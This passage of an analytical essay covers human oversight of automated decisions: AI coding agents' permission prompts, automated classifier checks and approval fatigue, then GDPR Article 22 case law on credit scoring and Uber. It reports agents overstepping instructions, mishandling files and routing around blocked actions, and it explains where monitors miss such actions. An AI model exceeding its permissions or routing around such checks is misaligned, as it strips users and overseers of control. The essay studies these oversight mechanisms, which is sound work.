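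The evidence on feedback is the weakest. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. Judges in Virginia also used sentencing risk scores less over time. Neither result shows that feedback helps people make better choices about when to rely on a tool. Penda already audited its clinical officers and gave them feedback on their performance, but experts still disagreed with most of the officers' responses to red alerts. In lending, there is no feedback on refusals.

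*Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge its output. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these contributes to oversight.

Another approach is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. In a simulation based on the knee experiment, withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans cut the estimated number of cases where the AI misled a clinician by 41.7%, and the number where it corrected one by only 3.2%. Estimated total mistakes fell by about 9%, from 290 to 265. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that hiding outputs helped most when people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, showing everything worked best. This method lowers coupling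 only where it does harm, but a lender would need to know in advance which scores are likely to be wrong.

### Green's critique and the charge of humanwashing

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In Green's view, these rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the promise of a human reviewer makes a tool look acceptable. Green concluded that the rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can adopt a poor tool, point to the reviewer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson and colleagues draw on this argument in their case against humanwashing.

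Wilson and colleagues extend the charge to suppliers and commentators. They say anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people and improve it where it was not.

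Reviewers may still be useful despite the Vaccaro result. People working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone but more accurate than people without it. The result is also an average, and the knee experiment is an exception. There, the AI was more accurate than the average clinician, but clinicians using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. An agency may also want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving the applicant someone to appeal to.

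The field experiments are a stronger answer to Green's first premise. Child-protection workers and call screeners did use their own judgement, sometimes against a tool's explicit instruction. But they were trained staff with independent information in particular workplaces, and an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers will do the same. Green's remedy allows for this, because it would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Someone who thinks reviewers are often effective could accept that requirement, since an agency with effective reviewers could provide the evidence of oversight.

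A stricter definition of oversight can close the loophole only if someone checks what the reviewers do. Under Baum and Laux's definition, for example, which excludes rubber-stamping, a clerk who approves everything would not count as a safeguard. But if no one checks what the clerk does, the agency can still claim to meet the definition.

The Allegheny County case shows why Green's second premise is harder to answer. The call workers compensated for many wrong scores, but they saw only the scores, not the inputs behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the software had displayed those inputs, although they might also have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records. Reviewers who correct individual cases can therefore protect families from a faulty tool without anyone learning that it needs repair.

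## Approval and default action in deployed AI agents

AI agents that write software prompt users for approval far more often than a loan office's scoring model does. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They can pause before an action and show a *permission prompt*, a request for the user's approval. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these a day. In 2026, several agent makers turned off most prompts by default. This removed the user's formal role in approving commands but left much of the surrounding work unchanged.

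### What happens if nobody acts

Companies deploy agents in seven main patterns, often combining several.

| Pattern | What a person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | Approves or refuses each action | The agent waits |
| Standing allow-rule | Approves a type of action in advance | Matching actions run |
| Approval of a plan | Approves the plan or sends it back | The planned work does not start |
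| Automated check | Steps in only if the check keeps blocking the agent | Actions that pass the check run, and the others do not |
| Review of finished work | Reads the result before it joins the main code | The change stays out, but the commands used to make it have already run |
| Scheduled or overnight run | Sets limits beforehand | Permitted actions run, and the settings decide what happens to the rest |
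| Agent approving another agent | Handles whatever the reviewing agent passes on | The reviewing agent's verdict takes effect |

Claude Code's Manual mode comes closest to asking for approval before every action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read project files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Codex asks less often because it works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that it needs permission to leave. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval.

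A standing allow-rule lets an agent take a whole class of actions without asking for approval each time. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026), and administrators can write permanent rules. Some rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" also allows any Python program the agent has just written. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had such a rule.

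An automated check gives the approver's job to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version from March 2026. That version automatically allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later. The second model, called the classifier, checks nearly every other action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or stops if the run is unattended.

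*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a person refuses. Refusing a command therefore blocks only one way of reaching the goal, whereas a clerk's decision on a loan application settles the outcome.

People usually review an agent's finished work at a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a change into a project's main code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs agents overnight and has finished pull requests to review by morning. This review protects the main code, but it cannot restore a file the agent deleted elsewhere. Reviewers may also have more work to check than they can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's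 non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Two permission settings can have opposite effects in unattended runs. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies any action that would normally trigger a prompt, unless someone has approved it in advance, while its "bypassPermissions" mode runs almost everything. For an action that nobody has approved, the coupling measure $K$ is about 0 in "dontAsk" mode and about 1 in "bypassPermissions" mode.

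When agents approve other agents, it can also become unclear who gave an instruction. If Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent receives the instruction as if the user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its check at the handover, when the task can still be identified as the first agent's idea, and again when the results come back.

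Some users object when a company adds an AI reviewer without asking them. In July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub launched a feature that automatically requested a review from its AI tool, Copilot, on every pull request to a project's main branch. It reversed the setting in August after users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026).

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

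Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 data, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A scale based on required approval would put the agent at the same level in both cases, because both require the user's approval.

The two figures are agreement rates, so neither measures how often people defer to the agent. Most commands are routine, and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan just to change one step. Still, users have reasons to look harder at plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 sessions to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as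 which commands to run. Users answering a permission prompt are therefore reviewing a kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Users get more information when they approve plans or file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but authorises whatever code the file contains. A user may approve it without forming any view of what it will do.

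People can also defer heavily to an agent on decisions that they do consider. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to study a data set and recommend a policy. The work included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the favoured answer 86% of the time.

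This trial measures $K$ almost directly, because the researchers set the output. The agent's preference raised the probability that an analyst would choose a given answer by 72 percentage points, so $K$ was about 0.72. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed the probability of switching by 53 points. Its effect on the final recommendation was 17 points and not statistically significant. Since both answers were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any answer.

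### One dangerous command among the prompts

To test permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the vendor recorded the answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

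This tests yielding because the right answer differs from the agent's proposal. A tester who read and understood the command would presumably have refused it, so a tester who approved it accepted the proposal in place of the judgement they would have made. On that assumption, testers yielded about 86% of the time.

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers caught six of them. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

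The study has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. A developer might look harder at a command that threatened months of work. Anthropic also makes the product, and it published the result to explain a change to it. Anthropic did not record what each tester thought of the command, so some testers may have read it and approved it because they lacked the expertise to see the danger. Paying more attention would not have helped them. Like the airport tests, the study measured only missed dangers, not false alarms.

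The testers' yield rate also fits poorly with the figures from ordinary use. If users refused only 13.6% of unwelcome commands, their 3% refusal rate would mean that about 22% of all commands were unwelcome, which seems high for mostly routine work. Users probably notice a command that takes their own project off course more often than the testers noticed the planted one.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study from outside the AI companies, found a much lower yield rate than Anthropic's 86%. Participants in its human-in-the-loop condition reviewed 238 actions that went beyond what the task required and approved 96 of them, or 40%. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, but their policies had already determined which actions those were. The people,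 tasks and actions all differed from Anthropic's, so the gap between 40% and 86% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. The gap does show that a yield rate measured in one workflow with one group of reviewers may not hold for others.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention after many requests for approval. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's results did not change with session length. Part of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of those who reach the fiftieth.

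Smaller studies suggest that many users aren't reading prompts even at the start. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Some users click through for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep working. A user may also have learned that the agent is usually right and decided that checking is not worth the time, as the principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

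Fatigue matters for coupling partly because people respond to it by changing the workflow. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. These developers still had formal authority over every command, but they had used it once, in advance, to avoid approval prompts.

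*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt had contained too little information for the user. These counts don't measure how risky either practice is, because nobody counted the sessions in which the same settings caused no trouble.

Asking a person for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose each session contains one dangerous command. One system shows the user ten prompts, with a 70% chance that the dangerous command is included. Another shows a hundred prompts and always includes it. If users catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see in the first system and 5% in the second, the first system stops about 12% of all dangerous commands and the second stops 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion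 with a more detailed model, in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper's results come from a simulation on scored agent actions, with no human subjects, so the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

Designers can also reduce the damage a careless click does. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Participants used "Always Allow" more often, but each click granted the agent less access.

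### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

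Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. In the terms used for the refusal queue, these users have replaced a gate with a veto window. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in the later study of 400,000 sessions, each message set off about ten actions on average. A user therefore has only a few seconds to stop any one command, and may notice it only after it has run.

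The interruption rate is also weak evidence of oversight. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In fields such as law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it.

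An agent can also create gates by stopping to ask the user a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Two models with the same permission settings could therefore require very different numbers of decisions from their users.

Developers' stated preferences are more cautious than this behaviour. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted 1,535 responses from 448 people onto a five-level scale by the highest level of autonomy each response accepted. The median was level 3, where the AI may do the work but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off, and 74% of responses were at or below that level. Another 10% accepted an AI that acts unless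 the developer vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation.

Three AI models did the sorting by majority vote, and agreed closely with two researchers who checked a subset. The sample of developers is less reliable. Of 8,000 people invited, 1,193 replied, and the researchers excluded more than half of those replies, mostly because they gave no substantive answer. All the developers worked for one company that strongly promotes AI.

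In the survey, developers who felt highly accountable for a task were also less willing to let AI do it at all, but accountability had no clear effect on whether they would make sign-off optional. Developers were more willing to give up required approval when a task's workload was heavy. If they act the same way in practice, they may drop the requirement when they have the least time to review the AI's work.

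### Removing the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on all plans, though users and administrators can change it.

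Other companies have built similar checks. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 actions that would otherwise have gone to a person, and only three ended with a question to the user. Automated review is optional in Codex, where the user is still the default reviewer. The coding tool Cursor turns on its automated check by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

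Removing the approval prompt is a large change under a classification by formal authority. On the OECD's scale, an agent that needed approval for each command moves from low autonomy to medium or high, depending on whether the user's chance to interrupt counts as a veto. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user moves from approver towards observer. Classifying by causal necessity gives a similar result, because commands can now run without the user.

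Coupling changes much less if the testers are a fair guide. Few users would type a dangerous command unprompted, so $K$ for such a command is roughly the probability that it runs once the agent has proposed it. The tester study then gives these values:

| | Prompt for each command | No prompt and no check | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | User approves every command | Agent may run almost anything | Agent may run what the check allows |
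| Is the user necessary? | Yes | No | Only after repeated blocks |
| $K$ for a dangerous command | 0.86 | 1 | 0.11 |

Removing the prompt without replacing it raises $K$ by only 0.14, or by 0.05 for someone who has already answered 50 prompts. The check lowers $K$ by much more. The last two columns are close together on formal authority and necessity, although a dangerous command is about nine times as likely to run in one as in the other.

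The figure in the last column is low because the agent's proposal is treated as the AI system's output and the check as part of the surrounding workflow. If the check is instead part of the system, the output is whatever the check lets through. Nearly all of that runs without a person's involvement, so $K$ is close to 1. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the agent gains no new access to files or the network. That is accurate about access, but the new reviewer is also an AI. A classification by coupling therefore has to state whether it measures the influence of one model or of all the models together.

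The small change in $K$ from removing the prompt also depends on the reviewers. At the 40% approval rate in the study of overreaching actions, removing the prompt would raise $K$ from 0.4 to 1. The same would be true for a developer who reads every command. Anthropic conceded in March that its check was arguably a step back for such users, because it had missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

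Evidence from ordinary use tentatively favours auto mode's check over manual approval. Anthropic's safety systems flagged a set of sessions from May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes. Developers who approve commands by hand may be working on more sensitive systems, where the same mistake does more damage.

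The new default need not conflict with what the Microsoft developers wanted, because most of them were describing sign-off on work, such as a piece of code, rather than on each command used to produce it. A team that runs its agents in auto mode and reads every pull request still has an approval step before the code takes effect. The tester study did not examine that step, but a team could test it by planting a fault in a finished pull request and seeing whether the reviewer merges it.

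## Automated decisions under Article 22 GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts loan refusals that rest on software alone. Such refusals affect the applicants, whereas a developer who turns off permission prompts mostly puts their own files at risk. If a clerk clicks to approve each refusal, the lender needs to know whether that click is enough to lift the restriction. Courts and regulators have answered only part of that question.

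### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the judges read Article 22 as having three conditions, all of which must hold:

- There is a decision.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances, health or reliability.
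- The decision has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

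Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only gives people a right that they have to invoke. The Court of Justice settled the point in *SCHUFA* by calling the article a "prohibition in principle", which means that a lender, for example, must comply even if the applicant never objects.

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in a decision before it takes effect, because the decision is then not solely automated. If a person reviews it only after the applicant complains, the decision was still automated, and the review is one of the safeguards the lender must provide. In version (c) of the refusal queue, where letters go out after 24 hours unless the clerk stops them, offering to reconsider refusals would not make them human decisions.

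Article 22 also applies either in full or not at all, whereas coupling comes in degrees. If the clerk's click takes a refusal outside Article 22, the applicant loses all of the article's safeguards, even when the clerk changes only one refusal in a thousand. Lenders therefore have a reason to add a human step whether or not it improves their decisions.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other firms how likely consumers are to pay. It calculates a score by placing a person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong.

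SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions. This is an argument from formal authority, in which SCHUFA decided nothing because it had no right to grant or refuse anyone a loan.

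Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ challenged that refusal in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

The Court answered yes, working through the conditions in turn:

1. **Decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
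2. **Solely automated.** The Court applied this condition to the calculation of the score, not to the bank's handling of the loan application. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automated.
3. **Significant effect.** The bank's behaviour came in only here. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

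The Court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score has a "determining role" in granting credit.

The Court supported this reading by arguing that a narrow one would leave the applicant unable to obtain information they had a right to. It would treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, so the agency would owe the applicant neither the safeguards of Article 22 nor an explanation of the logic behind the score. The bank might owe an explanation, but it generally could not give one because it does not know how the agency calculates scores.

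The judgment allowed SCHUFA's credit scoring only if one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court found only one that might apply, based on a German law on scoring, and had serious doubts about it because the law regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law met the requirements for the exception. If it did not, SCHUFA had been acting without a legal basis.

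### How far SCHUFA is a test of coupling

The SCHUFA judgment attached legal consequences to how closely an action depended on an output, even though a different party had the formal authority to act. The bank could have granted OQ a loan despite her score, but this did not help SCHUFA because banks so rarely did so. To "draw strongly" on a score is close to the ordinary meaning of tight workflow coupling.

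The Court of Justice did not say how to establish that a lender draws strongly on a score. On a reference of this kind, it interprets EU law and takes the facts from the national court, so it accepted the finding about low scores without discussing the evidence. It also set no threshold. The terms "strongly", "determining" and "in almost all cases" fit a bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores, but they are little help in judging one that refuses 70%.

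The finding is an agreement rate, so it does not show what the bank would have done without the score. A court that counted refusals would treat lenders A and B alike, even though only lender B's clerk draws strongly on the score, usually deferring to the software.

There is a practical case for accepting the cruder evidence, because few applicants could prove what a clerk would have decided without the score. They cannot run an experiment on a bank, and the bank holds the files that might show whether its staff exercise independent judgment. The Court did not discuss this, but a fair compromise would be to presume strong reliance when the refusal rate is high, and let the bank or agency rebut that presumption with better evidence.

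The finding also covers only low scorers. For a rule meant to protect people from unfavourable decisions, the response to low scores is more relevant than an average over low and high scores, such as the coupling measure $K$.

The Court did not directly address the clerk's sign-off. It applied the "solely automated" condition to the score, so it did not need to ask how carefully, if at all, a bank employee had reviewed OQ's file. An employee's work mattered only if it changed how often low scores led to refusal. The Court also left open whether the bank's own refusal was a solely automated decision.

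This matters for the refusal queue because the lender there runs its own model. Only two parties are involved, and the lender can explain its own scores, so the argument from the gap in protection is much weaker. The Court's broad meaning of "decision" could still cover a score that the lender both produces and uses, but *SCHUFA* does not settle this. Excluding such scores could let a bank avoid the judgment by buying the agency's model and running it in-house, while including them could bring a lender under Article 22 even if a clerk approves every letter.

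The test also creates a problem for the agency, because its legal position depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The same score could be an automated decision at one bank and ordinary information at another. A level based on formal authority, like the SAE levels for cars, avoids this problem because it can be assigned before anyone uses the product.

### Explanations and other uses of the judgment

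The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling clarified what the right to information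 secured in *SCHUFA* requires, but it did not define strong reliance.

An explanation of this kind covers how the data affect the score, so it leaves out coupling, which concerns how the score affects the decision. The applicant with the irregular income might learn how much a steady salary would have raised her score, but she still would not know whether the clerk would have accepted her without it.

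An Austrian case was closer to the clerk's situation. The public employment service planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the help they could get. Advisers were to have the final say. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service, reasoning that the advisers made the decisions. In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It held that the advisers' final say was not enough to rule out an automated decision, and sent the case back to determine how far their choices depended on the calculated result.

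This extends the reasoning of *SCHUFA* to an organisation that uses the output itself. It also shows that such a test takes a lot of work to apply. The lower court could read the employment service's rules to establish who had the final say, but it would need evidence of advisers' behaviour to find out whether they would follow the software. An override count like the one from the Polish job centres would not be enough.

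Hamburg's data protection authority drew a similar lesson from *SCHUFA* in December 2023. It argued that the judgment applies to AI tools well beyond credit scoring, and that whoever makes the final decision needs enough expertise and time to question the machine's suggestion.

### Real and token review

Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that processing is automated "where it is carried out without human intervention". Taken literally, this definition would put every letter that the clerk confirms outside Article 22.

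The EU's data protection regulators reject such a literal reading in their joint guidelines, WP251, finalised in February 2018. They warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

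In WP251's loan example, a decision is based on profiling but is not solely automated if a person decides whether to grant the loan on the basis of an automatically produced profile. The decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the applicant receives the result without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Under the guidelines, a recommendation falls outside the Article 22 rule if a human reviews it and takes account of other factors.

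These criteria mix formal authority with influence. A reviewer's job description determines their power to change a decision, whereas their "actual influence on the result" depends on coupling. Competence and access to data make influence possible but do not guarantee it. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment had the authority, the training and the scans, yet wrong AI advice still misled some of them. Their review was more than a token gesture, but an assessment of only authority, competence and data would have missed this influence.

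Influence raises the opposite difficulty, because even a poor reviewer usually has some influence. Lender B's clerk still overrides 40 outputs in every 1,000, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether that is enough. The guidelines are not binding, although courts and regulators often consult them. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with rules that depend on whether there is "meaningful human involvement" (wording from the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

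#### Uber's fraud team and Ola's scores

Dutch courts had to decide whether human reviewers played a real part in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour. Uber said that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the process and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

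On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown enough actual human involvement and that what it had shown was little more than a symbolic act. Uber's staff had taken the decisions remotely, at an office in Kraków, without hearing the drivers. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had.

Both courts considered the same workflow, in which no account closed permanently until employees acted, and those employees had the authority to clear a driver. Classifying the workflow by formal authority or by causal necessity would therefore support the District Court. The Court of Appeal, however, wanted evidence that the employees could exercise their own judgement. Nobody had asked for a driver's explanation of an odd route, which would have provided information independent of the software.

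The Court of Appeal did not measure how often the reviewers cleared a flagged driver, so its ruling does not establish their yield rate. The ruling's main practical contribution is that drivers do not have to prove what the Kraków team would have done without the software, which addresses the difficulty that *SCHUFA* left open. Uber held the records and employed the reviewers, and the court counted Uber's failure to produce good evidence against the company.

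In rulings of the same day, the Court of Appeal also dealt with scores that companies use internally. The ride-hailing company Ola had to explain how it used drivers' data to produce fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, which fed into ride allocation. Ola did not share these scores outside the company, so the ruling supports the view that Article 22 can cover in-house profiling. But Ola allocates rides in seconds, without a person confirming each one, so the ruling does not show how a court would treat an in-house score that someone signs off.

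#### Rulings that accepted the human decision

Some courts have treated a person's final decision as enough to avoid the rule on automated decisions. The clearest example is a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, also about SCHUFA but under the data protection law that preceded the GDPR. It held that scoring counts as an automated decision only if a lender decides on the score alone, with no further review of the substance. The rule does not apply if the score is merely a basis for a person's final decision. SCHUFA defended this position against OQ.

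The Austrian ruling of 2020 and the Amsterdam District Court's ruling of 2021 reached similar results under the GDPR, but higher courts overturned both. The German ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment for credit agencies. It may still hold for a lender whose staff consider each file, because the Court of Justice did not rule on that situation. The reversals suggest that courts are moving towards closer scrutiny of what reviewers do, though two cases are weak evidence of how courts elsewhere will rule.

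### The fine on Uber in 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's information rules. It calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023.

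The case began in France, where the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, for example for taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently, according to the authority.

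Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber said in August that it would appeal. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, by October Uber had appealed and stopped the violations, and no court had given a final judgment.

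The fine does not settle whether a rubber stamp counts as human involvement, because the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). On that finding, no one approved the account closures beforehand, so classifying by formal authority, necessity or coupling would give the same answer. If the appeal shows that people did review the permanent deactivations, the courts will have to consider the quality of that review, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023.

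A driver could contest a temporary suspension and get the account back, but lost the income from Uber as soon as the account was suspended. The European Data Protection Board's summary lists this loss as the consequence of the automatic deactivations. A review that comes after the harm has begun cannot reduce the coupling between the output and that harm, even if the reviewer is careful and often restores accounts. The length of the suspensions and the number of drivers affected are relevant to how serious the violation was, but not to whether a person took part in the decision.

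Another case, a collective action in the Netherlands, could test how far Article 22 applies to routine operations. According to a document published by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also breaks the rule when its system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. If no human is involved, the case will probably depend on whether a single fare or ride offer affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

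### The refusal queue under the different tests

A court or regulator would classify the three versions of the refusal queue differently depending on which test it applied. In the last row, the lender buys its scores from an outside agency, and the classification applies to the agency's scoring instead of the lender's refusal.

| Test | (a) Clerk judges first | (b) Clerk confirms a pre-filled refusal | (c) Clerk can only veto |
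|---|---|---|---|
| Any human intervention, read literally | Not automated | Not automated | Automated if the clerk never opens the file |
| Meaningful review, as in WP251 | Not automated | Depends on what the clerk reads and changes | Automated for unopened files, otherwise as in (b) |
| Determining role, as in *SCHUFA* | Unclear if clerk and score usually agree | Automated if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | Automated if low scores nearly always lead to refusal |

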